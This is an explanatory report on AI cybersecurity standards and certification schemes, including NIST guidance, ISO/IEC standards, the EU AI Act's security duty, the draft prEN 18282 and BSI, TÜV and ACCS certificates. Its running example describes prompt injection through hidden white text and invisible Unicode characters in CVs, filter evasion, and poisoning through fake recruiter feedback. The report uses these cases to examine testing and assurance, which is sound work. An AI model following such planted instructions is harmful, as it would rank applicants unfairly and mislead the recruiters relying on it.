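NIST's work starts from its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, whose current edition dates from 2025. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also discusses the limits of mitigations. Making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy, and most defences lack a mathematical guarantee, so a defence that performs well in tests may fail against a new attack.

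NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as the Cyber AI Profile, is broader. It applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework, a set of outcomes for an organisation to achieve, to AI. The profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, will give guidelines for managing the cybersecurity risks of AI systems and for using AI in cyber defence. NIST discussed the draft at a workshop in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, collects the participants' views for the next version.

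The control overlays are more specific. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for all kinds of information systems, and an overlay is a selection of those controls adapted to a particular use. In an annotated outline, NIST (2026) planned an introductory volume and four overlays, on predictive AI, generative AI, controls for AI developers, and agents. To write an overlay, NIST staff match the attacks in the taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, note which controls an organisation should already have, and tailor them to the use case. Each entry will give the identifier of the relevant attack, so readers can see which threat a control is meant to address.

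The overlay on predictive AI uses two examples, a system that predicts when machines will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. The screening system takes input from the public and learns from the results of interviews and hiring, so a dishonest applicant might influence decisions about later applicants as well as about himself. NIST is considering controls such as penetration testing, checks on inputs, and records of where components came from.

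The outline has 11 sample controls. NIST proposes additional explanation for all of them and a new setting for one, on vulnerability scanning, but no change to the wording of the requirements. If the sample is typical, NIST thinks much of AI security consists of applying familiar controls to new components. Least privilege, for instance, now means limiting the access rights of models and training pipelines as well as people.

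The overlays are behind schedule. NIST planned to release drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026 and to complete the series in 2027, if it had the resources. But the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), listed nothing newer than the January outline when the page was updated on 20 October. The title says "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The project still includes ordinary predictive systems. It also covers single agents and groups of agents, but the agent volume is planned for release last.

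### Privacy, and guidance from Singapore

ISO/IEC 27091, the privacy counterpart of ISO/IEC 27090, is also guidance. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091* describes a draft with a framework for analysing privacy risks, a clause on attacks and another on designing privacy into each stage of the life cycle. The attacks include membership inference, model inversion and the extraction of training data. The draft suggests countering them by limiting access to the model, anonymising the data, and filtering inputs and outputs. The consultancy found the draft's approach sensible but rather academic. National bodies were due to finish voting on the draft by the end of February 2026, and in June the 2025 draft was still the latest version on sale through ANSI.

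Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, with a companion guide to practical measures. Like ETSI, the agency arranges its advice by life cycle stage, from planning and design to end of life.

These documents overlap a lot, and a company may have to deal with several at once. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives the example of a coding agent sold in Europe as standalone software, which comes under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. The paper found no published mapping between ISO/IEC 27090, EN 304 223 and prEN 18282, the draft European standard meant to support the AI Act. A company that follows one of them therefore has to work out for itself how much of the others it has covered.

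| Document | Body | Status | Guidance or requirements | Pass mark for resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | SC 27 | Published October 2026 | Guidance | No |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | SC 27 | Draft International Standard (June 2026) | Guidance | No |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Published December 2025 | Requirements, with some recommendations | No |
| TR 104 066 | ETSI | Published July 2024 | Guidance | No; describes possible measures |
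| AI 100-2 | NIST | Current edition 2025 | Guidance | No |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Guidance | No |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | NIST | Outline, January 2026 | Guidance on selecting and adapting controls | None in the outline |
| Guidelines on securing AI systems | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Published October 2024 | Guidance | No |

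## What will the EU's AI cybersecurity standard require?

The EU's main standard on AI cybersecurity is still a draft, prEN 18282, which JTC 21 sent out for public enquiry in May 2026. Unlike ISO/IEC 27090, which contains no requirements, it would require companies to work out how someone could attack their AI systems, choose measures against those attacks, test the systems and document the results. It probably leaves companies to decide how much resistance to attack is enough.

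### The duty in the AI Act

The AI Act has detailed rules for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or running critical infrastructure, and AI that works as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The rules will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, after a postponement in July 2026.

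Article 15(5) contains the security duty. A high-risk system must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning
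- model poisoning
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

CEN-CENELEC define the last item, a model flaw, as a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation. They note that flaws exist whether or not anyone exploits them, so a flaw is not itself an attack. The article does not name prompt injection, but an example such as a hidden instruction in a CV could count as evasion, since the Act describes evasion as inputs designed to make a model err.

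The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that the Act does little to explain these attacks or what would be "appropriate", and suggests looking to the United States for guidance until the EU provides more. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has since listed applicable measures in a guide to the duty. Companies still need an agreed way to show that they have done enough, and the EU has planned several.

### Ways to show compliance

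A provider can always explain in its own technical documentation how its system meets Article 15(5). A presumption of conformity puts the provider in a stronger position, because authorities then assume the system complies unless they can show otherwise. EU law offers two such presumptions and a further route through the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Route | Legal basis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
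| Follow a harmonised standard | AI Act, Article 40 | prEN 18282 is a draft and gives no presumption |
| Obtain a certificate under the EU Cybersecurity Act | AI Act, Article 42 | The EU has no certification scheme for AI |
| Comply with the Cyber Resilience Act | Article 12 of that law | The law applies in full by the end of 2027 |
| Make the case directly | AI Act, Article 15 | Available, but without a presumption |

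A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* lists five foundational standards that JTC 21 is writing for the Act, on cybersecurity, trustworthiness, risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

The presumption covers only what the standard covers, and prEN 18282 leaves out conventional cybersecurity. Under the Act's recital on cybersecurity, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also take into account the underlying computer infrastructure, through which attacks can come. A provider that fully followed prEN 18282 but left its training server open to the internet would therefore have met only part of its duty.

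Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that is also a digital product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies two conditions. The product and its manufacturer's processes must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 demands. The manufacturer therefore still has to show that it has dealt with poisoning, evasion and the other attacks Article 15 covers, which limits the work this route saves. The AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness also still apply.

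The first standard for this second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A study described on an Eclipse Foundation mailing list says that a certificate under the EU's version of the Common Criteria, at the "substantial" level or above, gives a presumption of conformity with the Act, though manufacturers do not need one. For an AI product, such a certificate would be little evidence of compliance with Article 15 unless the evaluators had also considered attacks on the model.

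### Who assesses the system

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, providers carry out the assessment themselves, with no outside body, for most of the sensitive uses, including recruitment, education and critical infrastructure.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as cameras that pick out wanted people in a crowd. Providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. It examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and can run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

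AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment procedure in the law on those products. That procedure often involves a notified body, which then also checks that the AI meets the AI Act's requirements.

Together with the other harmonised standards, a finished prEN 18282 could therefore allow a maker of biometric systems to do without an outside assessor. A maker of recruitment software assesses its own systems with or without the standard, so it would mainly gain a presumption of conformity to rely on if an authority later questioned its work.

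Article 43 also covers updates, which the drafters of ISO/IEC 42007 found difficult. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This helps with expected retraining but less with an urgent fix for a newly discovered attack, because the provider could hardly have planned the fix in detail.

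### Plans for an EU certification scheme

The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a framework for EU-wide security certificates. Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* reports that by January 2026 the EU had adopted only one scheme under it, the Common Criteria scheme (EUCC). Schemes for cloud services, 5G and digital identity had stalled. The Commission planned to revise the law so that certificates could also cover how a company manages its risks overall, which would add another kind of certificate for organisations rather than products.

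ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has studied whether certification could cover AI. Pascu (2025), in *AI and Cybersecurity*, presented preliminary results and called them encouraging, but stressed that the work was a feasibility study and "not a full-fledged AI cybersecurity scheme". The presentation named several things that certification would need first:

- AI-specific controls in EUCC and in EUCS, the planned scheme for cloud services
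- evaluation standards specifically for AI and machine learning
- organisational standards that cover threats to AI
- guidelines for assessing the risks of particular AI systems
- products whose design allows assessors to combine different certificates

Pascu also listed retraining, continuous learning and the large differences between uses of AI as challenges. A certificate that suits a medical scanner may not suit a chatbot, because the threats, legal requirements and useful tests differ.

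ENISA promised a report and a public consultation for early 2025. Its later certification work, as described on its news pages, includes schemes for digital identity wallets and managed security services, and pilot evaluations that use EUCC for the Cyber Resilience Act, but none of these is a scheme for AI.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes supporting an EU centre of expertise in 2027 that would evaluate general-purpose AI models, including their cybersecurity risks and the effectiveness of providers' safeguards. The centre would help providers comply with the Act, but the Commission says it "will not be a conformity assessment body". Its evaluations could improve the methods that a future certification scheme needs. Under Article 42, a certificate can provide a presumption of conformity, but no AI-specific certificate exists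 yet, so harmonised standards are the more promising route for now.

### The draft standard step by step

The draft's scope opens the same way as the project's original proposal, BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, and most of that opening closely follows Article 15(5) of the AI Act. The draft applies to high-risk systems, though CEN-CENELEC allow others to use it. Its results feed into the risk management system that the Act already requires, and the draft does not set up a separate one.

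The standard has a clause on the overall framework and its required outcomes, followed by seven steps for the provider. The examples below are for a hypothetical company whose software ranks CVs.

| Step | Clause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Determine the relevant circumstances | 6 | Anyone can submit a CV, and recruiters mostly look at the top of the ranking |
| Identify vulnerabilities | 7 | The language model may follow instructions that it finds in a CV |
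| Identify threats | 8 | An applicant hides a line of white text asking for first place |
| Determine the risks | 9 | The trick costs nothing, and honest applicants lose interviews |
| Select and implement measures | 10 | The software removes invisible text before the model reads the CV |
| Verify and test | 11 | Testers hide instructions in hundreds of CVs and count how many work |
| Document | 12 | The provider records all this and tells recruiters how to use the software safely |

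The first step includes listing what an attacker might target. An annex on AI-specific assets is normative, meaning it is part of the requirements, but the annex on organisational controls only recommends that a company have an AI management system and include AI in its information security system. A provider could therefore conform to the standard without any management system certificate.

The clauses on vulnerabilities and threats each include a passage linking them to the other and to the measures. An assessor should be able to trace any measure, such as the filter for invisible text, back to the threat that justifies it. This should help expose providers that buy a security product without considering what it protects against. The clause on risk also covers risk acceptance, so the provider will have to decide which risks to accept.

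### Measures for each family of attack

Clause 10 is the longest, at about 12 pages. For each of the five items in Article 15(5), CEN-CENELEC wrote a subclause for every verb in the article: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Most of the 25 subclauses are less than a page long.

The verbs are easier to tell apart with an example. Suppose that the CV software learns from recruiters' decisions, and someone uses fake recruiter accounts to teach it to prefer graduates of one college. The provider might take these measures:

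- **Prevent:** accept feedback only from recruiters whose identity it has verified.
- **Detect:** watch for sudden changes in which applicants the model prefers.
- **Respond:** stop the model learning from feedback while staff investigate.
- **Resolve:** delete the false feedback and retrain the model.
- **Control:** limit how much any one account can influence the ranking.

CEN-CENELEC define control as limiting the consequences of an attack over time, so that the system can keep operating at an acceptable level of risk. Requiring this makes sense when prevention is unreliable. For example, a cap on each account's influence reduces the damage from fake recruiters even if nobody notices them. A cap is also easier to audit than a model's resistance to attack, because an assessor can read the limit in the settings and check that the software enforces it.

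The draft covers threats to generative AI in a single subclause of about a page, without separate headings for the five kinds of measure, although it defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. EN 304 223 has a similar weakness. The draft may be brief here partly because of the wording of Article 15(5), which it has to support, but makers of high-risk systems that use language models will probably need to look elsewhere for detailed advice.

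### Testing and acceptance criteria

The testing clause is about three pages long, with subclauses on resistance to poisoning, adversarial and confidentiality testing, exploiting the model or algorithm, and red teaming. Another covers "life cycle triggers", presumably the events, such as retraining, after which a provider has to test again. If so, the draft is stricter here than ETSI, which only recommends a new test after a major update.

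For adversarial testing, the provider has to identify the relevant attacks, design and run the tests, and address assumptions about what the attacker knows. Those assumptions can change the result considerably. For example, an applicant who knows exactly how the CV software filters hidden text can look for a way around the filter, while one who knows nothing about it has to guess. Two attack success rates are therefore comparable only if the testers made similar assumptions.

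Clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether a test result is good enough. It shares a page with two other subclauses on testing and the start of the clause on documentation, which leaves too little space to set pass marks for every attack on every kind of high-risk system, from exam marking to power grids. Under the clause, providers are probably meant to set and justify their own criteria, much as organisations set their own robustness thresholds under ISO/IEC 24029-3.

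The draft also does not adopt pass marks from other documents. A standard can make another document part of its requirements through a normative reference, but CEN-CENELEC state that this draft has none. Providers could still draw on the Common Criteria and the 24029 series for their tests, but the draft does not require this.

### "Objective criteria" and risks that remain

In the standard's scope, CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". In the introduction, they acknowledge that AI-specific risks "cannot be fully eliminated" and offer no guarantee against all possible attacks. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

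An AI standard could set an objective test even if everyone acknowledges that attacks outside the test might work. For example, it could set a maximum success rate for a defined set of attacks under stated assumptions. Similarly, a fire door standard can require a door to hold back flames for 30 minutes, even though the door may eventually burn.

The permission to use alternatives is harder to reconcile with objective criteria. There are good reasons to allow them, since techniques are immature, some do not suit every model, and requiring an unavailable defence would either keep useful systems off the market or encourage false claims. But the provider decides what is reasonably attainable and writes the justification. Most providers will also assess their own systems, and in those cases nobody outside the company has to agree with the justification before the system goes on sale.

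It is also unclear how binding this permission is. It appears in the introduction, where the drafting rules that CEN and CENELEC share with ISO and IEC do not allow requirements. Yet CEN-CENELEC write that users need to interpret and apply the document according to these principles. The answer could matter a good deal to a maker of biometric systems, which can still assess itself if a justified alternative counts as fully applying the standard, but otherwise needs a notified body.

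### Would two assessors agree?

Two assessors who visited the same provider would probably agree on many points, such as whether it has an inventory of assets, whether it has a measure against each threat, whether the tests took place and whether the documentation is complete. These checks have some value, because a provider that has never considered hidden text in CVs would fail them.

Two assessors could easily disagree about whether the system is secure enough. Suppose the provider tests its CV software by hiding instructions in 500 CVs, and 10 of them raise the applicant's rank. One assessor might accept this 2 percent success rate because a recruiter reads every CV near the top of the ranking. The other might reject it because applicants could share the successful wordings online for anyone to copy. The standard's scope, definitions and introductory principles do not settle which assessor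 is right. If the provider had set a limit of 3 percent in advance, both could agree that it had met the limit but still disagree about whether the limit was reasonable.

The definitions of risk also leave room for disagreement. CEN-CENELEC define a cybersecurity risk by the size and probability of "loss or disruption", and a note refers to harm to an organisation. They also include the AI Act's broader definition, which combines the probability and severity of harm, and the introduction mentions safety, health and fundamental rights. An applicant who cheats the CV software may cost an honest applicant a job but cause the provider very little loss. An assessor who concentrated on the provider's losses would rate this risk much lower than one who considered the applicants.

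The date of the assessment matters too, because the draft calls for mitigation in line with the state of the art. A defence that one assessor accepts in March may look outdated to another in September, after researchers publish a way to defeat it.

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes making such judgements more consistent by connecting the Act's vague terms to established principles of safety regulation, including the rule that companies should reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, a company has to adopt a further safeguard unless the effort would be out of proportion to the benefit. This would give assessors a common test, but they might still reach different conclusions about AI attacks because, while it is fairly easy to estimate what a filter costs, it is hard to estimate how many attackers it will stop next year.

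Agreement would improve if someone specified the attacks, assumptions about the attacker and acceptable attack success rates for particular uses. A later edition of the standard or a guide for one sector could do this for recruitment software, for example, without setting rates that also suit power grids.

### Status after the public enquiry

The CEN-CENELEC draft went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in its catalogue entry. At that point, the planned publication date was 12 January 2027. In Lithuania, the public could comment on the draft from 15 May to 14 July. The catalogue entries do not give the enquiry's result, so it is unclear whether the draft passed. In mid-November, StandICT, a European project that tracks computing standards, still listed the document under its draft number.

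A formal vote would normally come next, but JTC 21 may be able to skip it under an accelerated procedure. In that case, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version, which the committee would begin preparing immediately after publication, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the procedure applies to prEN 18282, national bodies that found the acceptance criteria too vague might still see them unchanged in the first edition.

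The standard would give providers a presumption of conformity only once it is published and the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft lists it as not harmonised.

Outsiders have to buy the draft to read it in full. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

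## What do today's AI certificates attest?

Companies can buy several kinds of AI certificate. The best established, for ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages its AI. Newer schemes cover individual products, and some include tests, mostly of accuracy, bias and ordinary robustness. Very few certificates involve deliberately attacking the system, and no general AI certificate yet appears to state how much resistance to attack an assessor measured.

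### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Clauses 4 to 10 contain its requirements for an AI management system. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks these requirements down into 159 questions for an auditor. The examples below are for the company that sells CV-ranking software.

| Clause | Subject | What an auditor might look for |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | A written scope that names the products and offices covered |
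| 5 | Leadership | An AI policy approved by senior managers |
| 6 | Planning | An assessment of risks, and of the software's impact on applicants |
| 7 | Support | Records of the developers' training |
| 8 | Operation | Evidence that staff carried out the assessments and dealt with the risks |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Monitoring results, internal audits and management reviews |
| 10 | Improvement | Records of what went wrong and how the company corrected it |

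Annex A adds 38 controls on subjects such as AI policies, data, the system life cycle and third parties, according to *AI Governance and Assurance*, a presentation by two BSI specialists (Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati, 2026). Some cover where data came from, verification and validation, and monitoring a system in use. The company compares its own risk treatment with this list and can leave out a control if it justifies doing so in writing.

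The control on verification and validation matters most for security. It requires the company to define how it tests its AI systems and by what criteria, but the company chooses both. A company that tests only for accuracy and never attacks its own model can still conform if it can defend that decision in its risk assessment.

### The audit and the auditors

The audit follows the general rules for certifying management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In the first stage, auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. They classify any failure to meet a requirement as a minor or major nonconformity, and the company must correct the major ones before it can be certified. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once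 a year.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for certifiers by adding AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, notably on what auditors have to know and how much time an audit needs. An auditor experienced only in office security might accept a risk assessment that an AI specialist would reject. When the standard came out, BSI's digital director warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and "radically different levels of assessment", quoted in National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*. BSI sells these audits and so has an interest in the warning, but the problem was real. Hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance services, and DIGIT reported that many of them are AI developers, which raises doubts about their independence.

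ISO/IEC 42006 should make certificates from different certifiers more comparable, but they still concern only the management system.

### How a certified company's model can be easy to fool

Suppose that the CV company applies for a certificate. Its risk assessment mentions applicants who hide instructions in white text, and the company has bought a filter that removes such text. Its test plan requires the filter to stop at least 95 percent of 200 doctored CVs, and the records show that it stopped 194, or 97 percent. The auditors check the plan, the results and the signature of the manager who approved them. They also find that one management review took place two months late, which is a minor nonconformity. The company corrects its schedule and receives the certificate.

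A week later an applicant writes the same instruction in invisible Unicode characters, which a computer reads but a screen does not display. The filter was built to look for white text, so it misses them, and the model ranks the applicant first. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites a study in which invisible characters, lookalike letters and similar methods got past widely used protective filters up to 100 percent of the time.

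The certificate is still valid, and nobody has lied. The company assessed the risk, chose a measure, tested it and met its target. Clause 10 now requires it to deal with the failure, and the auditors can check at the next surveillance audit that it did. The company could lose the certificate for ignoring the problem, but not simply because an applicant fooled the model.

Surve and colleagues illustrated the gap between conformity and assurance by auditing an invented company that runs autonomous vehicles. They also scored how mature each of its practices was, for instance whether staff monitored and improved it. Of the audit items, 89.9 percent conformed to ISO/IEC 42001, but only 34.3 percent of the conforming items reached the paper's "High-assurance" category. Under other reasonable definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 percent. Because the company is invented,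 the figures don't measure how common the problem is among real certificate holders. A high-assurance rating is also based on audit evidence, so it would not have revealed the invisible characters either.

The same paper discusses a real failure that involved no attacker. In October 2023 a vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. ISO/IEC 42001 did not exist yet, so the accident is not evidence about certified companies, but it helps show which faults an audit can find. Investigators found deficiencies in how Cruise communicated and reported the incident, which a management auditor could plausibly have noticed in advance. Technical tests are much more likely than an audit to reveal that the car would lose track of a person beneath it.

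Some certificate holders describe the certificate as if it covered the product. In the BSI presentation by Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati, the head of one certified company says the certificate lets it tell banks "it's safe to let this system review your data". A manager at a medical company says physicians can trust its system to give reliable and accurate guidance. Both products may well be good, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that they are.

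### BSI's product schemes

BSI, the British standards body, is also a commercial certifier. In October 2026 it launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, large language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). They join an older service, AI Performance, whose procedure BSI has published.

For BSI's AI Performance service, a client sends BSI its model, its data and its reported results. BSI specialists run tests, compare their results with the client's, and issue a report and a "Confirmation Letter". The service covers models that classify things, find objects in images or identify people. It is a one-off assessment, though BSI can also monitor a model periodically after release. One early client was DeepEyeVision, a Japanese company that uses AI to look for disease in retinal images.

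The standard for a pass depends on what the client claims. On its *AI Performance* page, BSI promises to verify that a system meets "the performance, bias and robustness claims made by the manufacturer". If a manufacturer claims that its face-recognition gate is right 90 percent of the time in poor light, and BSI's tests show the same, the claim is confirmed. If a rival claims 99 percent and its gate achieves 97, the claim is wrong even though the gate is better. The letter helps protect buyers against exaggeration, but they still have to read the figures to learn whether the product is good enough.

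The robustness tests seem to be mainly about ordinary conditions. BSI lists "robustness, stability, and resilience to change" in one description of the service. A blurred photograph would be a fair test of how a face-recognition gate handles bad weather, but a poor test of whether it can resist an impostor who has designed a pattern to fool it. BSI's *About AI Performance* page lists ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 among the documents behind the tests, but this technical report on neural network robustness cannot supply a pass mark.

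BSI accepts a spreadsheet of predictions that the client has already computed in place of the model itself. An assessor can use the spreadsheet to check accuracy and bias, but cannot try new inputs to find one that the model gets wrong, as an attacker would.

The language model scheme is for companies that have adapted a model to their own use. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* page describes technical tests of the model's outputs against "defined, measurable criteria". It mentions accuracy, relevance, safety and reliability, but not prompt injection or any other attack. Testers could easily add hidden instructions to the test set, so it makes sense for buyers to ask whether they did.

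The risk management scheme covers a single product but resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in its general approach. According to BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* page, assessors use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894 to judge how effectively a company identifies, controls and manages the product's risks. The CV company could probably pass this assessment too, since it had identified the hidden text and done something about it.

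The biometrics scheme is for companies that need an independent assessment under the EU's AI Act. BSI is accredited to assess systems that identify people at a distance, infer emotions or sort people by physical or behavioural traits. Security should matter more in this scheme than in BSI's others, because Article 15 of the Act makes it a duty. But while prEN 18282 is still a draft, assessors will have to judge what security is appropriate for each system.

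BSI somewhat overstates the need for such assessments. In their presentation, Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati tell potential clients that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI will have to undergo a third-party assessment, but most providers of systems for sensitive uses will assess themselves.

### TÜV and other European schemes

The TÜV organisations, best known in Germany for inspecting cars, will start selling joint AI certificates in 2027. TÜV-Verband's November 2026 announcement, *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, names three pilot partners: a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, a care advice project. Their experience will help shape the final criteria.

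*TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) describes three certificates that a client can choose from. "AI Core Check" covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems that are not high-risk. For "AI Risk Coverage", assessors examine documents and visit the site to see how the provider limits the risks of a particular use. Only "AI Assurance" adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system copes with unexpected inputs. An unexpected input may be a typing error or a deliberate attack, so this certificate's value for security will depend on which inputs the testers choose. Hesse remarks that a certificate has to make clear what was examined. This is especially important when three certificates carry the same well-known name.

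TÜV SÜD already sells a voluntary certificate for AI products. According to TÜV SÜD (2025), it confirms that a product meets "some or all" of the AI Act's general technical requirements. A buyer concerned about attacks therefore needs to check whether the certificate covers cybersecurity.

Partial coverage is common for understandable reasons. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took an emotion-recognition system from an art installation through a complete self-certification, using an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue has six dimensions, including safety and security. They assessed only reliability and fairness, mainly for lack of time, and did not examine the system's resistance to attack. The improved system met the reliability and fairness criteria. Their tests also exposed inconsistent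 performance and gaps in the documentation, which supports including tests in any product certificate.

The AI Trust Mark from Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, applies to a product. According to Nemko's *AI Trust Mark* presentation, however, the certificate concerns the processes behind the product and at first excludes "direct testing of the AI model". Nemko is open about this choice, which is defensible for a new scheme, but a customer who sees the mark on a product could easily assume that somebody had tested it.

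Public bodies are working on schemes as well. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (also abbreviated BSI) published a draft framework for auditing AI systems in July 2026 and took comments until the end of August, according to usd's *A5* (2026). A German national initiative has also produced a voluntary quality standard and a testing portal for AI below the high-risk threshold, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025).

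### Certificates that involve attacks

Two schemes address attack more directly. One is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the company AIUC. BSI offers certification under it through "independent audit and testing of safety, security, reliability, and operational controls", according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page. Combining audit and testing makes sense for agents, because an auditor can check whether an agent needs a person's approval before it sends money, and a tester can try to trick it into sending the money anyway. How much a buyer learns about the agent's resistance to attack depends on which tricks the testers tried and whether the buyer can see how many worked.

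The other certificate is narrower. The Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), a British certifier, tests whether biometric systems can detect injection attacks, in which an impostor feeds a deepfake video or altered biometric data directly into the software instead of holding something up to the camera. To be certified, a company has to detect and respond to these attacks successfully, according to Biometric Update's *ACCS to offer IAD compliance testing and certification*. Because the test uses the attacks themselves, a product that is easily fooled should fail. The certificate does not cover other attacks, such as poisoned training data.

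### Process, tests and measured resistance

Certificates can attest to a process, to the completion of certain tests, or to a measured level of resistance to attack. The table sorts the main schemes by what they attest to.

| Scheme | Issuer | Attack tests | What counts as a pass | What it attests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Many certifiers | Not part of the audit | No major nonconformity left uncorrected | Process |
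| AI Risk Management Assessment | BSI | None described | Effective management of the product's risks | Process |
| AI Trust Mark | Nemko | Excluded at first | Processes meet set quality standards | Process |
| AI Risk Coverage | TÜV organisations | None described | Provider limits the risks of the use | Process |
| AI Performance | BSI | None described | The manufacturer's claims are correct | Tests performed |
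| AI Performance for language models | BSI | None described | Defined criteria for the outputs | Tests performed |
| AI Assurance | TÜV organisations | Unexpected inputs, perhaps including attacks | Criteria not yet final | Tests performed |
| Agent certification | AIUC, offered through BSI | Security testing | Audit and tests of controls | Process and tests performed |
| Injection attack detection | ACCS | Yes, of one kind | Product detects and responds to the attacks | Tests performed, close to measured resistance |

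None of these schemes clearly belongs in the last group. The ACCS certificate comes closest, but its claim, "detects injection attacks", is a pass-or-fail result and doesn't give a measured level. A buyer could treat it as one if it came with details of the attacks used, the skill and equipment they required, and the share that succeeded. The agent certificate could also qualify if it came with the same information.

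Adding an attack success rate to the existing certificates would not be enough. Srivastava and colleagues note that the rate for a generative AI application is specific to the test session, so an auditor who repeats the test may get a different number. They suggest averaging many runs. They also warn against comparing applications by this rate alone, because it depends heavily on which attacks the testers use. For example, a banking chatbot may refuse every request for bomb-making instructions and still reveal a customer's balance to someone who asks in the right way.

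## Why has the work taken so long?

ISO/IEC 27090 took four years, about a year more than the longest schedule ISO committees normally plan for. The European cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, will have taken more than three and a half years from the Commission's request if it appears as planned in January 2027. Most of the time went into writing drafts and answering comments, which falls to a small number of experts. Voting periods took up little of it. The European committee also lost time to a dispute over an ISO text and to redrafting.

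### Four years for ISO/IEC 27090

ISO committees normally plan a project for 18 to 36 months. SC 27 started this one in 2022, according to ISO27001security, and ISO/IEC list 21 March 2024 as the end of the committee draft vote.

| Date | Stage | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Project starts | – |
| March 2024 | Vote on the committee draft closes | 15 to 27 months |
| April 2025 | Draft International Standard goes out | 13 months |
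| March 2026 | ISO registers the final draft | 11 months |
| October 2026 | Publication | 7 months |

The comment and voting periods took 26 weeks, only about an eighth of the total. The 13 months after the committee draft, when SC 27 had to deal with the comments, explain more of the delay. The final vote and publication, which should take about 12 weeks, took seven months.

The final draft came more than 36 months after the start, so SC 27 presumably needed the one extension that the rules allow. The project was late, but not extraordinarily so. ISO/IEC 42007, the framework for certification schemes, is roughly on schedule and will still take about three years.

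### The AI Act standards

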